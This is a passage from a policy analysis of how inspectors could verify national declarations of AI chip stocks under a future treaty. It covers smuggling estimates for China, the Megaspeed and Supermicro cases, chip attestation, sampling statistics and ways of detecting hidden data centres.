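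Failures among newer chips could matter more. If 1 per cent of a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents failed in a year, 200,000 would be lost, and at 5 per cent the loss would be a million. A state could exploit this uncertainty by reporting working chips as broken, and without serial numbers or remains, inspectors would face the same problem they had with Iraq's destroyed bombs. The problem will also grow, since owners will eventually scrap as many chips each year as they buy if sales level off.

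With these figures, the world account at the end of 2025 looks like this:

| | Million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Sold by the designers in the database | 20 |
| Sold by other designers | plus 0 to 2 |
| Scrapped, if chips last three to six years | minus 0 to 0.3 |
| Sold but not yet installed | minus 4 to 8 |
| In operation | about 12 to 18 |

The range does not include failures before the end of a chip's normal life, or any error in the estimate of 20 million itself.

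### What a 5 per cent error would mean

Because the stock is so large, even a small percentage error in estimating it could leave a lot of computing power unaccounted for. A useful comparison is Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, which was the largest AI data centre in the world in February 2025, with 200,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI.

| Stock in H100-equivalents | 5 per cent error | Clusters of 200,000 |
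|---|---|---|
| 10 million (illustrative) | 500,000 | 2.5 |
| 20 million (sold worldwide by the end of 2025) | 1 million | 5 |
| 53 million (projected for the end of 2026) | 2.65 million | about 13 |

No public estimate comes close to being within 5 per cent for every chip designer. The Nvidia model, the best of them, was off by 7 and 15 per cent for Nvidia's two main chip generations. The interval for Huawei's 2025 output is 170,000 H100-equivalents wide, which is nearly the size of the Colossus 1 cluster.

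Estimates from sales could therefore expose a declaration that left out half of a country's chips, but not one that left out a twentieth. To detect the smaller gap, inspectors would need the companies' own unit records. Commercial secrecy would be one obstacle, since prices and customers' names are valuable to competitors, but inspectors would need the number of chips and where they went, not the prices.

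### Distrust of the other side's companies

Sharing company records would help only if the other government believed them. China would have to rely on records from Nvidia, Google and Amazon to estimate most of the American stock, and the United States on records from Huawei and SMIC to estimate the Chinese stock. Either government could order a company to falsify its figures, or suspect the other of doing so.

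The Amazon case shows why an outsider might reasonably worry about relying on company figures. Epoch AI used satellite images, company statements and analysts' reports about two large Amazon sites to estimate a total of about 1.9 million Trainium2 chips, with a range of 1.3 to 2.7 million. Amazon's figure of 1.4 million was at the low end of that range, and Epoch AI accepted it. That was sensible, because a listed company can face legal action for misleading investors and normally wants to impress them with large numbers. But a Chinese official could point out that Amazon's figure was about a quarter lower than Epoch AI's own estimate. Under a treaty limit, American companies would also have a reason to report low numbers.

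One reply is that most existing records were made before anyone had a reason to falsify them. Nvidia, for example, did not report its 2023 revenue with a chip treaty in mind. This argument weakens as newer chips make up more of the stock. If the projection above is right, more than 60 per cent of the chips sold by the end of 2026 will have been sold in that year. Governments could preserve the value of the older records by asking companies to deposit sealed copies of their production and sales ledgers now, before negotiations give the companies a motive to change the figures.

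Suppliers in other countries make collusion harder, since TSMC and the Korean memory makers would have to falsify their books too. That argument may persuade neutral observers more than Beijing. South Korea is an American ally, and Beijing claims Taiwan as its own territory, so it would be awkward for Beijing to accept a Taiwanese company's records as evidence.

Each side could also check part of the other's account. Chinese companies bought most of the 1.2 million Nvidia chips made for their market, so China could compare their purchase records with Nvidia's sales. The United States could ask TSMC and Samsung what they sold that ended up in Huawei's chips. Neither check would cover the most important records, which are Nvidia's sales in the United States and SMIC's output. But if a company's records matched the other side's on every transaction that both could see, inspectors would have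 more reason to believe the rest, and they could start by asking about any mismatch.

The American objection to Chinese records is harder to answer, because there is less outside evidence to check them against, and that evidence is shrinking as Huawei uses more Chinese parts. South Africa overcame a similar problem by giving inspectors fifteen years of handwritten plant logs, and laboratories could test the handwriting and ink. A production database can't be tested that way, and someone could alter thousands of entries at once. Inspectors would have to compare SMIC's recorded output with evidence that is harder to falsify, such as its electricity use, its purchases of foreign materials and the chips themselves.

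## AI chips missing from the sales records: smuggling and resale

Company records can be accurate and still list a chip in the wrong country. Nvidia's books may show that it sold a chip to a server builder, and the server builder's books may show that it sold the chip to a cloud company in Malaysia. If someone then takes the chip to China in breach of American export controls, neither company's books change. Malaysia can't declare the chip because it has left. China might not declare it either, because its customs officers never recorded the import or because the government doesn't want to admit having it.

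Suppose a manufacturer ships 1,000 chips to Country A, and a trader there secretly sends 200 of them on to Country B. Country B declares only the 5,000 other chips that it bought openly.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Stock according to the sales records | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Stock declared and counted | 800 | 5,000 |
| Unaccounted for | 200 | 0 |
| Stock the country really has | 800 | 5,200 |

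The shortfall appears in Country A, which no longer has the chips, while Country B's account balances. The records still add up to 6,000 chips, so smuggling distorts estimates of each country's stock but not of the world stock. The country estimates matter more to an agreement that limits what each country may hold.

### Epoch AI's estimate of chips smuggled to China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world stock but roughly a third of China's.

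A smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a user in China, so the researchers estimated the number of smuggled chips twice, once from evidence of each step. For diversion from legal channels, they used indictments and press investigations. For resale, they used reporting on the Chinese market for these chips, including how many sellers there are and how much they sell.

They listed 12 alleged cases of diversion from 2024 and 2025, totaling about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. They then allowed for false or exaggerated reports, chips that never arrived in China, and undetected smuggling. Since none of these quantities is known, they used a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each one from a plausible range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results gives the interval.

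The detection rate matters most, as a simplified version of the calculation shows. If three-quarters of the chips in the largest case reached China, along with half of those in the second largest and all of those in the other cases, the total would be about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that reports are about 80 per cent accurate, which reduces the figure to about 150,000.

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total in H100-equivalents |
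|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1.5 million |
| 25 per cent | 610,000 |
| 80 per cent | 190,000 |

The full simulation gives a similar result, with a median of 530,000 and an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Its median detection rate of 25 per cent is based on estimates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips. The range assumed for this rate is also unclear, since Epoch AI gives the upper end as 80 per cent in the main text and 60 per cent in a note.

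The researchers estimated resale by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each sold. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in China, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips. The simulation used 38 to 150 sellers for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025, with most selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. For example, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000. The researchers raised the upper limit for April to July 2025, when the United States also restricted the H20 and, according to the Financial Times, smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of chips. They also added chips that buyers imported without a dealer. The result was 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

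The final estimate is a weighted average of the two simulations. Averaging narrowed the interval, which is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are independent. They are not entirely independent, because five small cases appear in both estimates and the Financial Times' billion-dollar figure may include servers from the largest diversion case. The true uncertainty is therefore probably wider than the published interval, which already runs from about one and a half to eight clusters the size of Colossus 1.

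### Earlier estimates

*Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, estimated that hundreds of chips, or plausibly the low thousands, would be smuggled into China that year. It estimated that a determined effort could bring in thousands to tens of thousands a year, though some of its simulations reached hundreds of thousands. A later estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of CNAS put the number for 2024 at about 140,000, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended their work to 2025.

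The table compares these figures with Epoch AI's. The two-year totals are medians of simulated sums, so they differ slightly from the sums of the annual figures.

| | CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 | Estimate of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| Chips, both years | 378,000 | 466,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
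| H100-equivalents, 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100-equivalents, both years | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The newer total is 23 per cent higher in chips but 47 per cent higher in computing power, because it assumes smugglers brought in more powerful models. For 2024 it assumes 83 per cent of the chips were H100s or H200s, against 67 per cent in the CNAS estimate, which had more of the older A100s. For 2025 it assumes about half were Blackwells, while ChinaTalk assumed more H100s. Some evidence supports the newer mix. The Financial Times found Blackwells widely available in China, and the largest American indictment describes shipments of them.

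The intervals overlap almost completely, but this is weaker confirmation than it would be if the estimates were independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its 2024 range for the number of sellers and most of its range for their sales from the CNAS model. Only the diversion estimate uses different evidence.

### Megaspeed

The second-largest case on the diversion list concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, since its founding in 2023. The chip count comes from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data, according to Thairath Online. Nvidia had found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 chips at the company's sites. Epoch AI converts the gap of 50,000 chips into about 111,000 H100-equivalents.

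As with Iraq's anthrax, a gap in the records does not show where the missing items are. The missing chips are 37 per cent of the imports, and an estimated 20 to 40 per cent of the chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 were not yet running, so Megaspeed might have had many in storage. Its links with Chinese customers such as Alibaba do not prove smuggling either, because American rules allowed companies to rent chips located outside China to Chinese firms.

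Nvidia's explanation has been incomplete. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's later reporting, which Stanciuc's outlet had not verified. In November 2025 Nvidia said its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. The next month it said it had checked more warehouses that held the missing hardware, but it did not say how many chips it had found there. Nvidia told Washington it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

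Bloomberg also found that the count Nvidia gave American officials of chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners was 50,000 too low. The reports don't establish whether these are the same 50,000 chips. If they are, the gap showed up only in the customs data, because Nvidia's sales figures would have matched its site visits.

Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, but Malaysian trade records show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips that November. The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that shipments after the block were worth more than $800 million. Nvidia says the US Commerce Department had allowed it to send parts and replacements. Either way, an inspector could not assume that deliveries stopped when the seller said it had stopped selling.

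Megaspeed denied on 15 November 2026 that it had illegally passed American chips to Chinese customers, according to Vedomosti's *Nvidia планировала продать чипы связанной с Megaspeed фирме* (2026). The Business Times reports that the company is conducting an internal investigation.

According to the Department of Justice (2026), the Commerce Department opened the American case in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales. In June 2025 American agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took charge of a criminal investigation, but it announced no charges against the company in its statement of 17 November 2026.

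On 23 November the Commerce Department placed Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, which in practice cuts them off from American technology. The department cited a "significant risk" of involvement in diversion but did not claim in the rule that any diversion took place (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). Liang (2026) reported the next day, in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, that the American and Singaporean investigations were both continuing.

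Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to re-export American AI chips, and its trade ministry says it never issued one to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*. The ministry and Malaysian customs are checking whether any of the imported chips left the country.

### Prosecutions

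By November 2026, American prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations, according to the Department of Justice. The amounts in the main cases vary widely. The last column gives Epoch AI's count of the chips involved.

| Case | Status | Amount alleged | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | Charges | $2.5 billion of servers, with $510 million explicitly said to have reached China | about 141,000 |
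| Megaspeed | Investigation, no charges announced | 50,000 chips missing | about 111,000 |
| Operation Gatekeeper | Charges and a guilty plea | At least $160 million, including attempted exports | 1,776 (Hao Global only) |
| ALX Solutions | Charges | About $1 million in payments from one Chinese company, plus other funds | about 1,600 |
| Janford Realtor | Charges | Nearly $4 million in payments | 126 |

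*Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, a review by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the amounts for the last three cases. Hao Global is the company of the defendant who pleaded guilty, and the belief that its chips reached China is based on its plea agreement. More cases have followed. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia employee, over 74 servers worth nearly $40 million. American authorities recently arrested a Californian man whom they accuse of smuggling more than $300 million worth of chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*.

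Supermicro and Megaspeed account for 89 per cent of the computing power on the diversion list. If all of Megaspeed's chips turned up in Malaysian warehouses, the list would shrink by 39 per cent, and the diversion estimate would fall too. The Supermicro figure is also uncertain. Prosecutors say a front company sent most of its servers on to China, but they explicitly trace only a fifth of the total there.

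Trade records reveal much less than criminal investigations, and they help only when the customs papers describe the goods truthfully. C4ADS (2026), an American research group, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to China and Hong Kong between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million, about half a per cent of the amount in the Supermicro case.

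### How a state could declare chips it officially does not have

If China held 2 million H100-equivalents and left out 660,000, it would declare 1.34 million. Under a limit based on that figure, the hidden chips would give China about 50 per cent more computing power than it had declared. It would therefore be strongly tempted to omit them even if their origin were not embarrassing.

China might not regard smuggled chips as illegal. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not a crime there, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the American measures an abuse of export controls (UA.News, *US confirms investigation into Singapore's Megaspeed*). But an honest list could help the United States find the smugglers. Nvidia could identify a chip's first buyer from its serial number, and investigators could follow the trail from there to the people who had moved it. By declaring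 them, China would expose its suppliers to prosecution and lose a source of chips.

A Chinese company that admitted to owning smuggled chips might also lose its US licences to buy advanced chips. By May 2026 the United States had approved the sale of more than 800,000 of these chips to Chinese firms, including 150,000 to Tencent and 75,000 to Alibaba, according to Vedomosti, although approved chips may not have been delivered. A company could try to pass off smuggled chips as licensed ones of the same model, which inspectors could detect only by comparing serial numbers with the seller's list.

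The Chinese government may not know the full number of AI chips in the country. Smuggled chips are missing from its import records, and it restricted imports of the H20 in 2025, so some buyers may have hidden purchases from Beijing as well as Washington. If the government compiled its declaration by asking companies what they own, the declaration could be incomplete even if no official lied.

South Africa's 1991 declaration suggests a partial solution. Its safeguards agreement required a list of nuclear material but not an explanation of where it had come from. A chip agreement could likewise require owners to declare the model, number and location of each group of chips, but not how they got them. Serial numbers would still reveal that history, so the verification body might have to keep them confidential. The United States might also have to promise not to prosecute anyone or punish any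 company on the basis of the declaration. The settlement of the CFE dispute similarly counted the disputed Soviet equipment without deciding whose reading of the treaty was right.

Critics could object that an amnesty would reward smuggling. If it covered every chip in the country on the day of the declaration, smugglers would have a reason to rush chips in beforehand, much as the Soviet army moved equipment east before the CFE count. A cut-off date before the start of negotiations would reduce that risk, but political opposition would be harder to address. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that in November 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell accused the Commerce Department of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings. Legislators who think enforcement is too weak would probably oppose an amnesty.

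Transit countries would face a milder version of the same choice. Malaysia would lose no chips by reporting that some of its recorded imports had gone missing, but it would be admitting to poor controls just as the United States was tightening its export controls. A new American rule adds licensing requirements for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

### Enforcement files as a check

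The exporting state already has evidence about some of the chips that a declaration might omit. American investigators can demand company documents, interview staff and copy the contents of computers, according to Morrison Foerster. In Operation Gatekeeper, they traced more than $50 million in transfers from China to one defendant. If their files contain serial numbers, inspectors could check whether those numbers appear in the Chinese declaration.

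The result could say something about chips that are not in the files. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and seeing what share of the next catch carries a mark. For chips, the equivalent sum is:

estimated total = smuggled chips declared × chips in the files ÷ chips that appear in both

Suppose a state declares 300,000 chips that no seller has recorded as being in the country, and investigators have the serial numbers of 20,000 chips that they believe went there. If 10,000 of those serial numbers appear in the declaration, the estimated total of such chips is 600,000, so the state has probably left out about half.

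This test works only if the state is as likely to declare a chip in the files as any other smuggled chip. A government that had read the indictments would make sure to declare the chips they mention, so investigators would have to use cases they had not made public. Chips that had broken or gone elsewhere would make an honest declaration look incomplete. The Megaspeed chips would therefore be a poor test until someone establishes whether they left Malaysia.

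China could also dismiss the files as fabricated, as North Korea dismissed American satellite images. Evidence accepted by a defendant in a plea agreement or tested in court would be harder to reject than an unpublished intelligence report. China might find files from Singapore and Malaysia more credible than American ones. The United States might be reluctant to share its own files while cases are open, because smugglers could learn from them which routes investigators had found.

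The files would be more useful if the exporting state knew which chips ought to be where. CNAS wrote in 2023 that the Commerce Department had no reliable way of knowing this, and proposed a registry of exported chips with random inspections. It calculated that if 10,000 chips were missing from a stock of a million, 229 checks would give 90 per cent confidence of finding at least one missing chip. If 10,000 were missing from 10 million, it would take about 2,300 checks. According to The Business Times, Nvidia said in late 2026 that it would begin requiring chip buyers outside the United States to use software that identifies where their servers are. To find chips that have already disappeared, investigators would still have to start from the last recorded buyer.

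## Checking a declaration of AI chips: counting declared chips and finding undeclared ones

Inspectors would count the chips at the sites a state declared and confirm that they were real. They would also have to search for data centres and warehouses missing from the declaration. Counting mostly requires access to the buildings. Searching is harder, because a site with fewer than about 10,000 chips looks much like an ordinary commercial building from outside.

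### Matching chips to the list

The simplest check is to compare the serial number on a chip or server with the declaration. Smugglers already know how to defeat it. American prosecutors allege that the defendants in the Supermicro case sent real servers to China and set out thousands of non-working replicas for inspection. *US charges three tied to Super Micro Computer with helping smuggle billions* (Singh, Freifeld and Nellis, 2026) reports that surveillance video showed workers using hair dryers to move labels from the real machines to the dummies. In written testimony to the House science committee, Gregory Allen cites a 2024 investigation by The Information, a technology news outlet, which found that smugglers with notice of an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines.

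A working chip is harder to fake than a label. Some AI chips contain a private key, a secret number stored in the hardware, and the maker keeps a matching public key. An inspector can identify such a chip by attestation, which starts with sending it a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key, and the inspector checks the signature with the public key. A dummy server fails because it has no key, and a recording of an earlier answer fails because the number is new each time. The inspector would also have to cut the server off from outside networks during the test, or the operator could forward the number to the real chip in another country and send back its answer.

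This test depends on the security of the chip and the honesty of its maker. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note that Nvidia, Google, Huawei and Graphcore have built or announced security features that could support it. The researchers expect hackers to be able to defeat the current versions, however. Anyone who extracted a chip's key could make another device pass as that chip. A maker under government pressure could also put a valid key in a dummy, so American inspectors might distrust Huawei's keys and Chinese inspectors might distrust Nvidia's.

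For chips with no usable key, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras. The cameras would mainly make sure that declared chips stay where they are, and would also stop sites from lending each other chips between visits. Inspectors could also run a standard calculation on some chips and time it, since a dummy or a much weaker chip would fail.

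Scher and Thiergart think this approach could start immediately if governments allowed access. Engineers could also attach a small second processor, with its own key, to each existing chip. But the second processor could only authenticate the chip from then on, so inspectors would have to establish that the chip was genuine when the engineers attached the processor.

### How many chips to check

Testing every chip in a stock of millions would take too long, so inspectors would test a random sample. If a share q of the listed chips is absent, the chance that n random checks find at least one absence is

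1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose that 1 per cent of the chips are missing and inspectors make 300 checks. Each check has a 99 per cent chance of finding the chip in place. The chance that all 300 checks find the chip in place is 0.99^300, or 4.9 per cent, so the inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip.

| Share of listed chips absent | Number absent from a list of 2 million | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
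|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200,000 | about 30 |
| 1% | 20,000 | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 200 | about 30,000 |

The number of random checks needed to detect missing chips depends on the share that is missing and hardly at all on the length of the list. But the same share of a longer list is a larger number of chips. If inspectors checked 300 chips at random and found every one in place, they could be 95 per cent confident that less than 1 per cent of the listed chips were missing. On a list of 2 million, almost 20,000 chips could still be missing.

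The inspectors must also draw the sample from the whole list. Suppose a state lists 100 sites with 10,000 chips each, and one of the sites is empty. If inspectors pick 300 chips at random from all the listed chips, they have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one listed at the empty site. If they reduce travel by picking three sites at random and checking 100 chips at each, the chance falls to 3 per cent. Sampling from the whole list would take them to about 95 of the 100 sites. Attestation over a network would reduce the travel, if inspectors trusted the keys.

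An absent chip is not proof of cheating, because chips fail and owners send them away for repair. If 1 per cent of an honest owner's chips were out for repair, a sample of 300 would include three of them on average. Inspectors would need to see the repair records or the broken chips.

Sampling cannot test whether the list is complete, as with the 900 declared machines in the earlier example. If the state kept another 100,000 chips in ten unlisted buildings, every listed chip would still be present, so q and the chance of detection would both be zero.

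Inspectors can improve on this inside declared buildings by also picking chips from the racks and looking for them on the list. If a chip isn't listed, the state's declaration of that site is incomplete. Inspectors would need other evidence to find the ten unlisted buildings.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip with a secure key can also provide evidence of its location. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number and measures how long the signed answer takes to come back. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of the round trip. An answer within five milliseconds puts the chip within 500 kilometres of the server. A cautious inspector would use a limit of 750 kilometres, to allow for a radio link, which is faster than fibre.

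For example, a chip that answers a server in Singapore within five milliseconds cannot be in Hainan, an island province in southern China nearly 2,000 kilometres away. An answer from there would take almost 20 milliseconds by fibre and at least 13 by any route. With several servers, inspectors can narrow the area further, because the chip must lie within range of all of them.

A fast answer proves that a chip is near the server, but a slow one proves very little about its location because network traffic, indirect cable routes and the time the chip takes to sign all add delay. An operator can also add delay on purpose. Accuracy therefore depends on a server being close to the owner's declared location.

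The method works better for detecting chips that have crossed a border than for checking a national list. If a state moved chips from a declared data centre to an unlisted building 30 kilometres away, the round trip would change by about 0.3 milliseconds, which ordinary variation in network delay could hide. The check would still show that the chips were in the country, but inspectors would need a trusted device inside the declared data centre to confirm that the chips were there.

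Scher and Thiergart identify theft of the chip's key as the main weakness of location checks, because anyone who had the key could answer from wherever the chip was supposed to be. They think the checks would probably need chips to be better protected against tampering than they were in 2024.

### The US Chip Security Act

Members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop chip smuggling to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to none in March 2026 (ZDNet Korea, *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, 2026). By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, but it was not yet law (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

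The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad, within a year of the Act becoming law. The committee's version did not require location tracking. The definition of the mechanism, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), also covers periodic on-site audits.

Rehman objects that the word "periodic" allows inspections at predictable times. The objection is sound, since in 1992 a few hours' notice gave Russian regiments time to move tanks out of a site before it was inspected. Data centre operators who knew the date of a visit could do the same with chips, although removing thousands of installed chips would take longer than driving away tanks.

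The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him they could do it, though never in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review, to which Nvidia did not respond. Nvidia later decided to require foreign customers whose main business is renting out AI chips to use its location software, Fleet Intelligence, which supports Foster's account.

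The Act would do little to help with a first declaration of existing chips. In the committee's text, the requirement applies to chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. It would probably not cover a chip already installed in Malaysia unless that chip moved again. The Act also does not cover chips that stay in the United States, which has most of the world's AI chips, or Huawei's chips in China.

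### What gives away a data centre

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which the building has to get rid of. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) works out how visible this heat makes sites of different sizes.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer could see outside | Comparable places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers beside a building of about 2,000 square metres | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 MW |
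| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of hospitals and hotels | Up to 30,000 data centres, and many other buildings |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioners on something the size of a 12-metre container | Millions of commercial electricity customers in the United States alone |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, if nobody is trying to hide them. But the evidence is thin. It comes from one experiment, in which Joshua Clymer trained a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below, which used 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods.

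The threshold is a level of power, so the amount of computing that can stay below it grows as chips improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a later version of Scher and Thiergart's report, puts the improvement in performance per watt at about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, a 10-megawatt site that could run 10,000 H100s could run the equivalent of about 26,000 H100s with chips two years newer.

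Inspectors could also use electricity records to look for undeclared chips. A data centre uses a lot of power day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use power steadily, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. Inspectors would need electricity companies to cooperate, which a cheating state could prevent.

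A state could avoid the grid by generating its own power. Scher and Thiergart estimate in the 2025 version of their report that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce. Koopmanschap and Barten add that private generation may attract less attention as governments encourage ordinary data centres to supply their own electricity.

A building that looked normal might still use too much power for its apparent purpose, so the two methods together would produce a shorter list of suspects than either alone. Inspectors would then need the right to visit places the state had not listed. Visiting every known data centre above 10 megawatts would take 1,325 inspections by the upper estimate, about five times the number NATO members scheduled during the CFE treaty's baseline period. That would be expensive but possible, though inspectors could not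 do the same for 30,000 smaller sites.

### Sites built to be hidden

These estimates assume that the owner has not disguised the building. If the owner tries to hide the site, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide.

The sea is one suggested hiding place for undeclared chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed, which would use 150 to 200 megawatts. The Chinese company Highlander already runs a small data centre about 35 metres down, off Hainan. At this depth, the paper calculates, a current above roughly 0.17 metres per second would spread the hypothetical cluster's heat so widely that the change in surface temperature would be lost in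 natural variation. In calm water the surface could warm by 0.7 to 2.4 degrees, enough to notice. Listening devices would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres of the cluster, which usually means inside the other state's territorial waters. Even then, the hum of the transformers would sound like other electrical equipment along the coast.

Teague and his co-authors think construction would be easier to detect than operation. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the heavy power cables such a site needs, and most of them broadcast their positions. Repairs would also be a problem for the operator. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions during a 54-day training run on 16,384 H100s on land, about one every three hours. Engineers often have to fix faulty network connections by hand. Teague and his co-authors therefore expect a cheating state to prefer a mine, or an ordinary industrial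 building that can receive its equipment in normal deliveries.

Inspectors would not find a site this way if its cable was laid before inspections began. This is a problem for any baseline, because the hidden sites that matter most at the start of an agreement already exist. Inspectors can still look at old satellite images, as the IAEA did at Yongbyon, where earlier pictures showed a lower storey that workers had since buried. Permits, equipment orders and company documents from the construction period may also survive.

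### Owners and insiders

Financial and sales records identify the owners of far more chips than satellites can locate. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has located sites holding only 15 per cent of a world stock of 20.2 million chips, but has attributed 15.7 million, or 78 per cent, to named companies. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China's share and 3.4 million belong to smaller or unknown owners elsewhere. The 20.2 million total matches Epoch AI's figure in H100-equivalents, so these counts are probably in that unit rather than physical chips.

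They expect researchers could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit holds only if known owners are honest about where their chips are. A company that bought 200,000 chips openly could keep some at an undeclared address, though inspectors would at least know whom to question.

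People who work at a hidden site know things satellites cannot see. Iraq admitted filling weapons with biological agents only after Hussein Kamel defected. A large AI data centre needs builders, electricians, network engineers and suppliers, and any of them might talk. Smaller sites employ fewer people, so this source of information is also weaker for them.

Governments can encourage people to report violations by paying them. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, a bill that the Senate passed in 2026 would give informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected after they report illegal chip exports. The Commerce Department would have to investigate credible reports within 60 days, and employers could not punish informants. The House still had to vote on the bill.

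Such a law might bring in evidence from traders and employees of server companies. An engineer at a secret government data centre would take a much greater risk by informing, because their employer would also control the police. Informants under a treaty would need a way to reach inspectors without their government finding out, and possibly somewhere to live afterwards.

### Tracking chips or searching for buildings

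Scher and Thiergart argue that governments should mainly track chips and treat the search for secret data centres as a supplement. Developers are learning to train one AI model across several data centres, so a state could spread its chips among buildings too small to attract attention. A search for buildings also has to cover the whole country, while nearly all advanced chips pass through a few factories. Inspectors who find a large data centre still have to find out whether it contains AI chips.

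This argument is strongest for chips that have not been made yet, because inspectors at the factory can record each one before anyone can hide it. For existing chips, inspectors have to begin with what the owners declare. So Scher and Thiergart's plan starts by using declarations and inspections to locate the chips at one point in time, and then monitors them.

Koopmanschap and Barten similarly conclude that if governments control every new chip, the only chips left to find are those that were already hidden when the agreement began. The search would be hard, but the hidden stock would not grow. If legal production continued, the hidden stock would also shrink as a share of the total. A million hidden H100-equivalents would be 5 per cent of the chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025, but about 2 per cent of the total projected for the end of 2026. If the agreement froze production, the share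 would stay the same or rise as declared chips wore out.

### Six layers of verification

Because each method has gaps, Baker and colleagues propose combining six largely independent layers of verification. These would check compliance with rules on large AI projects, which they define as using thousands of advanced chips for several months. The owner of such a project could break the rules in four ways: lie about what declared chips are doing, report prohibited work honestly and hope nobody objects, use declared chips for unreported work, or use chips that inspectors do not know about. A first declaration mainly has to deal with these unknown chips, which could be in a declared data centre or a separate one.

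| Layer | How it works | Use for chips made before the agreement |
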